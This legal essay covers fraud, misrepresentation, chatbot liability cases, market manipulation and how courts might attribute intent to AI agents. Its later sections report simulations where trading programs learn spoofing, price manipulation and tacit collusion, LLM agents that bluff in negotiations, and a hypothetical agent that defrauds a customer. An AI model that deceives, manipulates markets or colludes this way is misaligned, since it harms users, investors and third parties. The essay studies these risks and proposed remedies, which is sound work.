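Two years later, the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that fraud does not require the victim to lose money overall. Stamatios Kousisis and the painting company he helped manage won work on a Philadelphia bridge and railway station by promising to buy about $6.4 million of supplies from a disadvantaged business, but that business only passed on invoices for a fee. The painting was good, and the company argued that Pennsylvania had got what it paid for. All nine justices upheld the convictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Kousisis v. United States and the Reach of Federal Fraud Statutes* (2025) explains that the injury is that the victim spent money in reliance on lies. In this respect the crime is wider than the tort of deceit, for which Pennsylvania would have had to show an economic loss.

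The materiality requirement keeps the crime from covering every lie in a sale. Under the traditional test, a false statement is material if a reasonable person would attach importance to it, or if the speaker knew or should have known that this listener would. Justice Barrett cited an 1840 Maine case in which a horse's owner falsely said it was one known as "the Charley", and a man traded a colt and five dollars for it. The owner was guilty even though he claimed his horse was worth just as much. The government proposed a stricter test, under which the lie must go to the essence of the bargain, and the Court left that question open. Amy Howe reports that Justice Gorsuch feared Barrett's approach could turn courts into "morality police" who punish harmless lies.

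*Ciminelli* matters more for persuasion in general, because it means the wire fraud statute protects people's property from lies but not their decisions. Someone who lies to make a friend leave her husband or change her vote has not committed wire fraud unless he is after money or property. England's Fraud Act 2006 has a similar limit. Under section 2, a person commits fraud if he dishonestly makes a statement that he knows is, or might be, untrue or misleading, intending to gain money or other property or to cause a loss of it. The offence does not require anyone to believe the statement.

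### Careless and innocent falsehoods

Since *Derry v Peek*, English law has developed other ways to hold careless speakers liable. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for a client. The House of Lords held that a speaker who takes on responsibility for a statement can be liable in negligence for financial loss. The bank escaped liability only because it had given the reference "without responsibility". The Misrepresentation Act 1967 goes further when a false statement leads the listener to enter a contract with the speaker. The speaker must then pay damages unless he proves he had reasonable grounds to believe what he said.

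Consumer law can impose liability without fault. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement, omission or practice as deceptive if it is material and likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. The FTC does not have to prove that the seller intended to mislead or that anyone was misled. It considers the overall impression an advertisement makes, so an advertisement with a misleading headline may be deceptive even if its small print is accurate.

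Section 18 of the Australian Consumer Law prohibits conduct in trade or commerce that is misleading or deceptive, or likely to be, and it too applies to honest businesses. In *ACCC v TPG Internet* (2013), an internet provider had advertised unlimited broadband for A$29.99 a month. Less prominent text said that customers also had to rent a home phone line for another A$30. The High Court of Australia held that the advertisements were misleading, because many people would absorb only the headline, and it restored a A$2 million penalty. (The penalty was for breaking narrower rules, since section 18 itself carries no fine.)

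Suppose a shop advertises that a freezer will keep food frozen for 48 hours in a power cut, when the true figure is 12. Marta buys one for a remote cottage, and a 20-hour power cut ruins everything in it. Her chances of compensation depend on how the mistake happened and which law applies.

| What happened | Deceit (England) | Negligent misstatement (England) | Section 18 (Australia) |
|---|---|---|---|
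| The manager knew the figure was false | Marta wins | Marta wins | Marta wins |
| The manager misread the data sheet | Fails: honest belief | Marta wins, if the shop took on responsibility for the claim | Marta wins |
| A reputable laboratory had mixed up two models | Fails: honest belief | Fails: the shop took reasonable care | Marta wins |
| The manager knew, but Marta never saw the advertisement | Fails: no reliance | Fails: no reliance | No damages for Marta, but a regulator can act |

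The FTC could act against the same advertisement in all four cases, but Marta could not sue under the FTC's statute herself. She might also have a claim in contract or, in England, under the Misrepresentation Act. The laboratory's mistake is most like the case where a company tests a chatbot carefully and the chatbot still makes something up.

### False statements by chatbots

The best-known early case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to Air Canada's website chatbot, a passenger who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused because its policy, set out on a page the chatbot had linked to, did not cover completed trips.

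The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, applied the law of negligent misrepresentation. He found that Air Canada owed Moffatt, as its customer, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer, since nothing suggested that one part of the website was more trustworthy than another. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He awarded C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

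PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* concludes that companies are liable for what their chatbots tell customers, whether or not the error was intentional. The decision does not support so broad a conclusion, because it was based on negligence. Air Canada did not explain what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers never had to decide how much testing would have been enough. An airline with good evidence of its testing might have won.

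A German medical practice tried something like that defence and lost. On 3 April 2025 a consumer association asked the chatbot on the practice's website whether its two owners, who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick, were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot answered that they were and offered an appointment. Both are doctors, but neither has a specialist qualification. The practice argued that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on accurate material, that nobody controlled its individual answers, and that the public knows AI makes mistakes.

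In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ordered the practice to stop. It held that the answers were the practice's own commercial conduct because the practice had enough control over the chatbot. The practice had shown this control after the complaint by adding an instruction and a filter that blocked the word for "specialist". DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the ruling consistent with *Moffatt*, but the legal basis is stricter. The association was enforcing unfair competition law, so it did not have to find a patient who had relied on the answer. The ruling was not final as of June 2026, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the practice could appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

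False statements by AI can also harm people who never used the system. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) explains that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, described a publishing house as running subscription scams. A Munich court held Google directly liable (LG München I, 2026). It treated the summaries as Google's own content, so Google could not use the protection that EU law gives to hosts and search engines. The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). MediaPost reported in June 2026 that Google was challenging the ruling. A Hamburg court also held the operator of the chatbot Grok liable for the chatbot's false claim that a German association received government funding, according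 to the OECD's *German Court Holds Chatbot Operator Liable for AI-Generated False Claims* (2026).

An American court gave much more weight to warnings. A journalist using ChatGPT had received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in Walters's defamation suit. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong and did not believe the claim. The judge also found no proof that OpenAI had been negligent.

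If the companies in all these disputes were responsible for anything, it was for errors they probably did not want, so a customer would struggle to prove deceit. In April 2025 a support chatbot at the software company Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Nobody at Cursor had anything to gain from the invented rule, and a co-founder had to tell customers that no such policy existed.

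### Praise from a trusted assistant

The law is lenient towards puffery on the assumption that customers discount a seller's boasts. Burtell and Woodside doubt that this holds for AI. They note that the FTC does not evaluate claims such as "this is the best product ever", presumably because people recognise advertising when they see it. The same words might be much more persuasive from a personal assistant that the customer trusts, so they suggest that regulators may need a different approach.

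They offer no experiment to support this, but existing law could accommodate the argument. The FTC's test already depends on how reasonable consumers would understand a claim in the circumstances, which could include months of good advice from the same assistant. The case of the "most desirable" tenant also supports the argument. If a user asks an assistant which pushchair to buy and it says one model is best for her, she will probably assume it has compared several. If the manufacturer paid for the recommendation and the assistant compared nothing, it has implied something false about how it chose, even if the pushchair is excellent.

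### Truthfulness as a limit on an AI system

A rule against false statements is one of the easier limits to test. A reviewer can check many claims one sentence at a time.

A developer would first have to choose whether a system should be honest, meaning that it says what it believes, or truthful, meaning that it says what is true. Burtell and Woodside take this distinction from *Truthful AI*, a 2021 paper by Owain Evans and colleagues. Honesty resembles the standard in *Derry v Peek* and has the same weakness, because a system that formed its beliefs carelessly could meet it. Burtell and Woodside also warn that rewarding honesty could encourage a model to deceive itself. The narrow version of truthfulness in *Truthful AI* is closer to negligence, because it forbids falsehoods that the system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. It seems the better starting point,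 since a reviewer can apply it without determining what a model believes.

But a persuader can meet the standard of narrow truthfulness and still mislead. Suppose Owen, a nurse in Leeds, asks a recruitment agency's AI assistant whether to take a job in London. It truthfully tells him that the salary is £7,000 higher and that the hospital has an excellent reputation, but doesn't mention that his rent would rise by £9,000. Owen would wrongly conclude that he would be better off, even though everything the assistant said was true.

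The law on half-truths suggests a remedy, in which a reviewer asks what a reasonable person in Owen's position would believe at the end of the conversation and checks whether that is true. This is close to the broad version of truthfulness, which also forbids using true statements to mislead. It takes more judgement, because every answer leaves something out. Materiality helps the reviewer decide which omissions count, since almost anyone considering the move would care about the rent but not about the colour of the hospital's walls.

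Even this wider rule would not stop the assistant from using Owen's feelings to persuade him. It could give him the correct rent and then tell him every evening that he is too talented for Leeds, that patients in London need him, and that he will always regret staying. The first and last statements are opinions, and the second may well be true. If Owen moves because he can no longer bear the thought of disappointing anyone, he has no claim for deceit, because he had all the facts.

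## Market manipulation

Unlike most liars, a trader on a stock exchange can mislead strangers without addressing them, because everyone watches the same prices and orders and treats them as evidence of what other people want.

Suppose shares in a company trade at $10.00, and Vera wants to sell 1,000 of them. The exchange publishes an order book, which lists traders' current offers to buy and sell. Vera posts orders to buy 20,000 shares just below the highest bid, where nobody is likely to accept them straight away. Other traders, many of them computer programs, see a surge of demand and raise their bids to $10.02. Vera sells her 1,000 shares at that price, gaining two cents a share, or $20. She then cancels her buy orders, and the price drops back to $10.00. If she buys back 1,000 shares after each sale and completes the cycle 1,000 times, she makes $20,000 before fees.

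Traders call this spoofing. The buyers who paid $10.02 lost what Vera gained, though they had never heard of her. Together, her orders gave the false impression that somebody wanted another 20,000 shares, even though none of them contained a false statement and exchanges let traders cancel orders.

### Decoy orders

Michael Coscia was the first person convicted under the American criminal ban on spoofing. In 2011 he hired a programmer to write software for trading futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something such as copper or oil at a later date. The software placed a small order at the price Coscia wanted, then several large orders on the opposite side of the market, which moved the price towards the one he wanted. It cancelled the large orders when the small order went through, when a fraction of a second had passed, or when anyone began to fill them. Then it did the same in reverse.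 A full cycle took about two-thirds of a second. In about ten weeks, Coscia placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million.

Coscia argued that the large orders were real, since anyone quick enough could have accepted them, and that other high-speed traders also cancel most of their orders. A federal appeals court rejected this defense in *United States v. Coscia* (2017). An honest trader cancels an order because something has changed since he placed it, whereas Coscia had designed his large orders to avoid being filled. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled about 36% of his small orders but only 0.08% of his large ones. His programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy. The court upheld his three-year prison sentence.

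Prosecutors have also charged spoofers with ordinary fraud. In *United States of America v. James Vorley and Cedric Chanu*, two traders argued that wire fraud requires an express false statement. The district court disagreed, much as the English appeal judges had when they upheld Lord Kylsant's conviction over a prospectus that contained only true sentences. In August 2025, three former JPMorgan traders argued instead in *United States v. Smith* that their sham orders had not misrepresented an essential element of the bargain. (The buyer of Vera's shares, for instance, got the shares he ordered at the price he agreed to.) The appeals court rejected this too, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The Supreme Court had left a similar question about materiality open in *Kousisis* three months earlier.

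### Intention or effect

The main American rules depend on what the trader intended. Section 9(a)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 forbids a series of trades that creates an appearance of activity in a security, or moves its price, if the trader's purpose is to induce others to buy or sell. Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) made under the same Act, forbids fraud in connection with buying or selling securities. The Commodity Exchange Act covers futures, and Congress added a ban on spoofing to it in 2010.

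Article 12 of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation first defines market manipulation by its effect. It covers any order, trade or other behaviour that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply, demand or price of a financial instrument, or that holds its price at an artificial level. The UK kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU.

| Rule | What the trader must do | Mental state |
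|---|---|---|
| US: Securities Exchange Act, section 9(a)(2) | Make trades that create apparent activity or move the price | Purpose of inducing others to trade |
| US: Rule 10b-5 | Deceive someone in connection with a securities trade | Intent to deceive; most courts also accept recklessness |
| US: Commodity Exchange Act, spoofing ban | Bid or offer | Intent to cancel before anyone accepts |
| EU: Article 12(1)(a) | Give, or be likely to give, a false signal, or fix an artificial price | None stated |
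| EU: Article 12(1)(c) | Spread false or misleading information | Knew, or ought to have known, that it was false or misleading |

To act against Vera, an EU regulator would have to show that her buy orders were likely to mislead people about demand. It would not have to prove what she was thinking when she placed them. She would have a defence if she had legitimate reasons and was following a market practice that a regulator had formally accepted. EU law does not require member states to criminalise manipulation unless it is serious and intentional, so the effect-based test is used mainly for civil penalties.

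An intent requirement protects honest traders. Market makers, firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, cancel most of their orders as prices change. If every order that turned out to mislead somebody broke the law, they might post fewer orders, which would make it harder for everyone else to trade. But a program can spoof without anyone having planned it. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates American futures markets, has advised that reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd (2022), in *Learning Not to Spoof*, suggests that an algorithm that spoofed by accident might therefore not break the rule.

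### Relying on a price

Regulators can punish Vera without finding anyone who lost money, but an investor who sues for damages usually has to prove that he relied on the misleading statement, which is difficult if he never saw it. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed this problem in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). The company Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was discussing a merger, when it was in fact talking to Combustion Engineering, which offered $46 a share in December 1978. Shareholders who had sold after the first denial sued under Rule 10b-5.

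The Court first had to decide whether uncertain merger talks were material. Some lower courts had treated talks as immaterial until the companies agreed on a price and structure. The justices preferred to multiply the probability of the event by its magnitude. Suppose a share trades at $50, and a merger that would add $20 has a 10% chance of happening. That chance is worth $2 a share, so a reasonable investor would want to know about it. If the chance were one in a thousand, it would be worth two cents a share, and few investors would care.

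The Court accepted a theory of reliance called fraud on the market. It holds that the price in a busy, open market reflects what the public has been told, including any lies. Someone who trades at the market price therefore relies indirectly on those lies, so a court can presume reliance without asking each shareholder what he read. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that its statement did not affect the price, or that a particular investor would have sold anyway. Justice White objected in dissent that many people trade because they think the market price is wrong. The Court reconsidered the presumption in 2014 and kept it.

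A shareholder could use the same theory if an AI system gave thousands of users a false story about a bank and the bank's share price fell, even if he was not one of those users. He would still have to prove that someone responsible for the system intended to deceive investors or was reckless, because the presumption does not establish either.

### Honest numbers chosen for profit

Some market signals are based on opinions. LIBOR, the London Inter-bank Offered Rate, was an average of the interest rates at which large banks said they could borrow, and contracts around the world used it to calculate payments. Suppose 16 banks each submit a rate, and the administrator drops the four highest and four lowest and averages the rest. If one of the middle eight submits 2.54% instead of 2.50% and stays in the middle eight, the average rises by 0.005 of a percentage point. On a $10 billion contract,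 that increase is worth $125,000 every three months to whichever side receives payments at that rate.

Tom Hayes, a trader, had asked rate submitters to choose figures that suited his trades. An English jury convicted him of conspiracy to defraud in 2015, and he received 14 years in prison, which the Court of Appeal cut to 11. Another jury convicted Carlo Palombo in 2019 over EURIBOR, a similar rate for the euro. Hayes admitted trying to influence the figures but said he wanted submitters to pick only from the range of rates at which their bank could really borrow. His trial judge told the jury that if a submitter had considered commercial advantage at all, the rate could not, as a matter of law, be genuine or honest.

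The UK Supreme Court unanimously quashed both convictions in *R v Hayes; R v Palombo* (2025). Working out a bank's borrowing rate to two or more decimal places required judgement, so a submission was false only if it did not represent the submitter's actual opinion. A jury might well infer from the trading motive that a submitter did not believe his figure, but the judge could not draw that inference for them. The justices thought there was "ample evidence" on which a properly directed jury could have convicted Hayes. An American appeals court had already reversed the convictions of two LIBOR traders in January 2022 (UK Supreme Court case page). The month after the British ruling, the Serious Fraud Office said that several other convictions over benchmark rates were potentially unsafe (Dalling and Kell, 2025, *UK Supreme Court Decision in R v Hayes/Palombo*).

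The decision fits the law of fraud, which does not treat a sincere opinion as a lie merely because the speaker profits from it. But if a submitter always picks the end of an honest range that helps his bank, people who depend on the benchmark lose money even though he believes every figure. EU law now addresses this in Article 12, which also covers any behaviour that manipulates the calculation of a benchmark, whether or not the figure is false.

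An AI system that appraises houses could behave in the same way. If it earned its operator a commission, it might learn to give the highest defensible valuation every time. A reviewer could check for this by comparing a few thousand valuations with the eventual sale prices to see whether the errors favoured the operator. Asking whether each valuation was the system's genuine opinion probably wouldn't produce a useful answer.

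### Algorithms that learned to manipulate

Researchers have shown in simulations that a trading program can discover manipulation when its only instruction is to make money. An early experiment, *Does an artificial intelligence perform market manipulation with its own discretion?* (Mizuta, 2020), used a genetic algorithm, which starts with random trading plans, keeps the most profitable, and combines and alters them over many generations. Each plan consisted of 800 decisions to buy a share, sell one or do nothing, in a market with 900 simulated investors, some of whom bought when prices were rising.

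After 15 million simulated runs, the program's best plan was to buy heavily at the start, which pushed the price up. The trend-followers kept buying and pushed it higher, and the program sold to them. When Mizuta tested plans against a fixed record of past prices, which trades could not change, the program did not discover manipulation as a strategy and bought shares that were cheap. The result shows only that a program can discover manipulation. Mizuta ran the experiment once, and the simulated investors used the same random numbers every time, so the program could fit its plan to one market.

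Byrd wrote a spoofing program by hand and tested it among 1,010 simulated traders. It harmed the ten traders that read the order book. The others did slightly better, presumably because those ten had been exploiting them. He then replaced the spoofer with a program trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. This program was rewarded for profit, and it learned to spoof on its own. Its possible actions were sufficient for spoofing, since they included placing bids just below the market price and cancelling them.

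Byrd also tested a remedy. He trained a detector to score the program's latest 20 actions from 0 to 1 for their resemblance to spoofing, and used the score to reduce the reward. With a score of 0.9, a profit of $100 would count as $10. The program stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have by spoofing. The detector has to be trained on examples of the forbidden behaviour, so it would be less useful against manipulation that nobody has identified yet.

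In a later experiment, manipulation more closely resembled ordinary persuasion. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, gave a trading program control of a language model that posted about shares on a simulated social media feed. At each step the program chose how many shares to trade and how positive or negative the post should be. A second trader read the feed and bought or sold according to the sentiment of the posts. The first program learned to increase its profit by manipulating that sentiment. The second trader followed a fixed rule that treated the feed as reliable, so the experiment does not show how well this would work on people.

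Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026), in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, studied a market where large trades move the price less, per share, than small ones. In their main set-up, a trade 15 times as large moves the price only about 1.3 times as far. A trader can therefore push the price up with many small purchases, then sell the shares in larger blocks without pushing it down as much. When prices were moderately volatile, their program found profitable strategies of this kind without being given a model of the market. It also beat a method that was given the right equations but had to estimate the numbers in them. Neither approach worked in very volatile markets. The experiment is good evidence that such programs can learn to manipulate prices. Because the program had to start and finish with no shares, it could profit only by moving the price, so the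 experiment is weak evidence that programs would manipulate prices when honest trading is also profitable.

### Collusion without an agreement

Trading programs may also learn to avoid competing with one another. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulated two programs that repeatedly traded an asset whose true value they knew, alongside less informed traders. The programs earn more if both hold back, because if both trade heavily on what they know, the price quickly moves to the true value and their profits shrink. They could not communicate, and each pursued only its own profit. Each of the 1,000 sessions ran until the programs' strategies had not changed for a million periods.

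The programs learned to trade cautiously. In markets with little random trading, their profits were about 10% higher than under competition, which was about three-quarters of the extra profit a perfect cartel would earn. When an artificial shock moved the price sharply, as cheating by one program would, both traded aggressively for about two periods and then became cautious again. If the programs could not see the previous price, the extra profit disappeared. In markets with a lot of random trading, the programs were cautious for a different reason. After a few unlucky losses, they avoided bold trades and did not try them often enough to correct the mistake. Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity".

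Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that collusion means a secret agreement, and these programs had none. This is largely right under current American competition law, since courts look for communication or shared intent. But other investors lose just as much whether or not the programs agreed. Dou and colleagues found that collusion made prices less informative and markets less liquid.

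Another objection is that the programs may not have been enforcing anything. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) copied a running market, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for one period, and compared its rival's behaviour with the original. In the trading game, programs similar to those of Dou and colleagues held back nearly as much as a cartel would (86% of the way from competitive trading to the cartel level), but the rival did not react to cheating, and cheating was profitable. With less random trading, the rival reacted weakly, but cheating was still profitable. This supports the "stupidity" explanation and casts some doubt on the other one.

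Tran and Yu also tested language models. Those that traded without instructions to punish never punished, and they earned no more than competitive profits. In a separate price-setting game, GPT-5.2 retaliated against price cuts but reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several models wrote about price wars but never started one. A small model trained against a cheating rival learned to match the rival's price cuts. In four of nine training runs, two copies of that model then kept each other's prices high.

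Other studies of language models found more coordination. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), sellers colluded much more when they could message one another, as the survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports. Oversight by a regulator reduced the collusion, and pressure from an authority figure increased it. High prices alone are poor evidence of collusion, because *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) suggests that language-model traders may settle above the competitive price even when they are not cooperating.

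Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations, but regulators have started to warn about the risk. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that trading models might learn that market stress is profitable and act to make it more likely. It added that AI could facilitate collusion or manipulation without the human manager's intention or knowledge. In December 2025 FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned that an AI agent with a badly designed reward could make decisions that harm investors or markets. The SEC has already approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning.

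Manipulation law may not cover collusion of this kind even in the EU. Every order from the programs that held back was a genuine offer to trade. A regulator could argue that the programs kept the price at an artificial level, but it would first have to establish what the price would have been if they had competed.

### Protecting a signal that everyone uses

Market manipulation law protects a shared source of information, so it can apply even when no one can name a victim. A developer could borrow the idea and forbid an AI system from creating a false impression of how many people want or believe something. Suppose a town council plans to close a library, and a campaigner asks an AI agent to stop it. The agent opens 5,000 email accounts and sends the council a different letter from each. Every letter makes a fair argument, and none states who wrote it. The letters work like Vera's buy orders.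 A reviewer who checked them one at a time might find nothing false, but the council would badly misjudge how many residents cared.

The EU's test suits this case better than the American ones. Under a rule modelled on Article 12, the reviewer would compare the number of letters with the number of people behind them, and would not have to work out whether the agent meant to mislead anyone. The rule would need a defence like the EU's, so that the agent could still help 5,000 real residents write their own letters. The rule would also work for petitions, product reviews and followers, because a reviewer can check those numbers too.

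Extending the rule to opinions themselves would be much harder. A market has a price that anyone can measure before, during and after a manipulator's trades. When Vera cancelled her orders, the price fell back by two cents, which is good evidence of how far she had distorted it. Public debate has no comparable measure. Opinion polls are slow and imprecise, and people disagree about how much support the library deserves, so nobody could say that support had reached an artificial level. Good arguments also change opinions, so a rule against changing them would forbid most of politics.

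One EU rule covers persuasion that contains no false signal. Under Article 12, a person commits manipulation if they take a position in a share, publish an opinion about it and profit from the effect on its price without properly disclosing the conflict of interest, even if the opinion is sincere. A developer could apply the same rule outside finance by requiring an AI system to disclose any stake its operator has in the user's decision, such as a commission from a hospital the system recommends.

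Disclosure would not help if the operator had no stake to disclose. Suppose an AI financial adviser with two million users concludes that a property fund is too risky and tells all of them to sell on the same morning. The fund's price collapses, and investors who have never used the adviser lose their savings. Because the advice and the sell orders were both genuine, neither the American rules nor the EU's ban on false signals would clearly apply.

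## Whose intention counts when the persuader is an AI

Solicitation, incitement and deceit all depend on what the persuader intended or knew. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or prosecute it, and the people behind it may have intended no harm. They may only have set it a goal, such as making $1 million on a retail web platform (Kolt, *Governing AI Agents*, 2025), and left it to work out what to say to customers.

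In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines an AI agent that defrauds someone because its user told it to keep an online business profitable. Suppose the user is Dana, who sells lamps. Her agent writes to Frank, a former customer, and offers him a share in a nonexistent warehouse for $8,000. Frank pays, and Dana, who doesn't know about the offer, assumes the money came from lamp sales.

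Frank can probably cancel the deal and recover his money from the shop, since American contract law allows this even when an important false statement was innocent. If the shop is bankrupt, he will have to seek the money from someone else. To sue the agent's developer for deceit, he would need to find someone who knew that the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, and nobody at the company has heard of him. Prosecutors would face the same difficulty. They also could not treat Dana or the developer as an accessory, because, as Ashton (2021) points out in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, an accessory must help with somebody else's crime, and software cannot commit one.

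### Objective standards for the people behind the system

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. They also propose that where a human would be liable only for acting with purpose, knowledge or recklessness, the people who design, maintain or deploy a program should be liable if they fail to take reasonable care. Stricter duties would stay as they are, so a firm whose human advisers owe clients the highest standard of care could not lower that standard by replacing the advisers with software.

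A judge who applied this to Frank's case would not have to decide what the agent was trying to do. She would ask whether a sensible developer would have foreseen that an agent told to make money might lie to get it, and then what the company did about that risk. Ayres and Balkin's discussion of defamation gives some idea of the evidence. They would examine how the company chose its training data, whether it built filters, how thoroughly it tested the model and whether it kept the model up to date. They compare a language model that invents a criminal record for someone to a badly designed product. They think a careless journalist is a poor comparison, because a model does not investigate a story before publishing it. (This is less true of systems that search the web before they answer.)

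English courts once applied a similar presumption to people. In *DPP v Smith* (1961), the House of Lords held that a person intends the natural consequences of an act if a reasonable person would foresee them. Ashton reports that English law soon dropped this test because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter. That objection has little force when the only result is that a company pays damages, but it would have much more if prosecutors used the presumption to send a developer's employees to prison for a crime that requires intention.

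Objective standards might also suppress useful speech, because developers who fear liability may make their systems avoid whole subjects. Ayres and Balkin answer that listeners' rights do not change the standard. Courts do not excuse a speaker who knowingly defames a politician just because the public wanted to hear the claim. This answer is weaker than it looks, because it concerns a speaker who has already failed a subjective test, which Ayres and Balkin want to replace with one that is easier to fail. Developers might then make chatbots withhold true accusations that a newspaper could have printed without being liable.

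### Gaps in the law of negligence

Ramakrishnan also favours holding developers to a standard of reasonable care, but shows that existing negligence law would not help Frank. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an inaccurate audit report, and a lender relied on it and lost money. New York's highest court rejected the lender's claim because people generally owe strangers no duty to protect them from purely financial loss. Ramakrishnan imagines a famous share trader whose parrot escapes and makes clever-sounding remarks about the stock market. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice has no claim against the trader. Under the current rules, Frank likewise has no claim against the developer of the agent that cheated him.

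Ramakrishnan proposes that courts recognise a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents whose behaviour would be an intentional tort or a crime if a comparable human had done it. A general duty not to enable fraud would go too far, since it would let victims sue a programming teacher whose pupil went on to commit fraud. A developer is more closely involved than the teacher, because it made the agent and gave it its tendencies. Many developers have also promised governments to guard against such behaviour. The proposed duty has some precedent in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court upheld a claim of negligent supervision against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider.

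Frank would still have to prove that the developer was careless, which normally takes an expert witness. Many independent testers used to work for the leading AI companies or depend on them for access to their models. Ramakrishnan therefore proposes that a clear malfunction should be enough to get a case to a jury, which could infer carelessness from the agent's behaviour alone. A chatbot would count as malfunctioning if it urged a user to kill himself or if, as the Soelberg estates allege happened, it confirmed a user's plainly delusional belief that his relatives wanted to murder him. But liability of any kind gives companies a reason not to look for dangers in their own systems, because whatever they find could become evidence. Ramakrishnan accepts this and concludes that governments also need to supervise developers before anything goes wrong.

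Intention still matters under the proposed duty, because an honest mistake is not deceit. If the agent had confused Dana's shop with a company of the same name that really owned a warehouse, a comparable human would not have committed the tort. A court would need some way to tell such mistakes from deceit.

### Inferring intention from behaviour

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that courts already know how to attribute intentions to an AI, because they have always inferred people's intentions from their conduct. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller insisted he had been joking, because his words and behaviour had seemed serious. American courts also convict companies, even though companies have no minds.

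Gervais and Nay would have a court consider five factors:

- how much the system decided for itself
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- how risky or sensitive the setting was

In Frank's case, the agent came up with the warehouse unprompted. If it had also answered his doubts with forged photographs and then a discount, a court could reasonably conclude that it was trying to get his money and had not just made an error.

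The paper supports the first two factors with two experiments. In one, an agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the researchers' software repeatedly disrupted its work, for example by corrupting the server's configuration. Over 50 trials the agent often changed its methods but never switched to a different task, even when it gave up. In the other, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. Nobody had told them to bluff, but they invented budget limits and costs to get better terms. An AI coding tool, Claude Code, designed and ran both experiments with little human steering, so the details deserve some caution. The negotiations are better evidence about persuasion, since the web server trials mainly show that an agent sticks to its assigned task.

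The last three factors are not really evidence of what a system was aiming at. A system is no more likely to have intended a harm because its developer cannot explain it, or because its users are children. Gervais and Nay would probably accept this, since they regard legal intent as a tool for allocating responsibility. They would attribute the agent's conduct to the company behind it rather than blame the machine. For criminal cases, they suggest considering whether the company was reckless in releasing the system. A company that knows its agents bluff, and lets them negotiate with the public without safeguards, may be consciously ignoring a serious risk. That could support a charge of reckless deployment, an offence they would like legislatures to consider, but not a charge of solicitation, which requires purpose.

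*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) uses a system's behaviour only as evidence about the people behind it. A court would examine how the system pursues goals, how it predicts the results of its actions and what safeguards it has, as stand-ins for intent, foresight and care. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and it launches other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can say the request was innocent, and the developer can say the system has many lawful uses. The court would draw a graph of everyone who built, adapted, deployed or instructed the system, and use the evidence to divide blame among them. If Dana's agent didn't check investment offers, that would count against the developer, unless Dana had switched the check off.

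Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a score for an AI system's intentionality. Evaluators would rate its purpose, foresight, initiative, persistence over time and coherence from 0 to 4, then average the ratings. In their example, an assistant that drafts contracts scores about 3.0. This puts it in the second-highest of five levels, where they suggest having a lawyer approve its key clauses. A developer could lower the score by shortening the system's memory or restricting what it does unprompted. Nobody has validated the test yet, and Chiappetta and Mahari warn that systems might behave differently under evaluation. The score could help a regulator decide how closely to supervise a system, but it would not help Frank much, because he has to show what the agent was aiming at when it wrote to him, and even a system that scores 4 can make an honest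 mistake.

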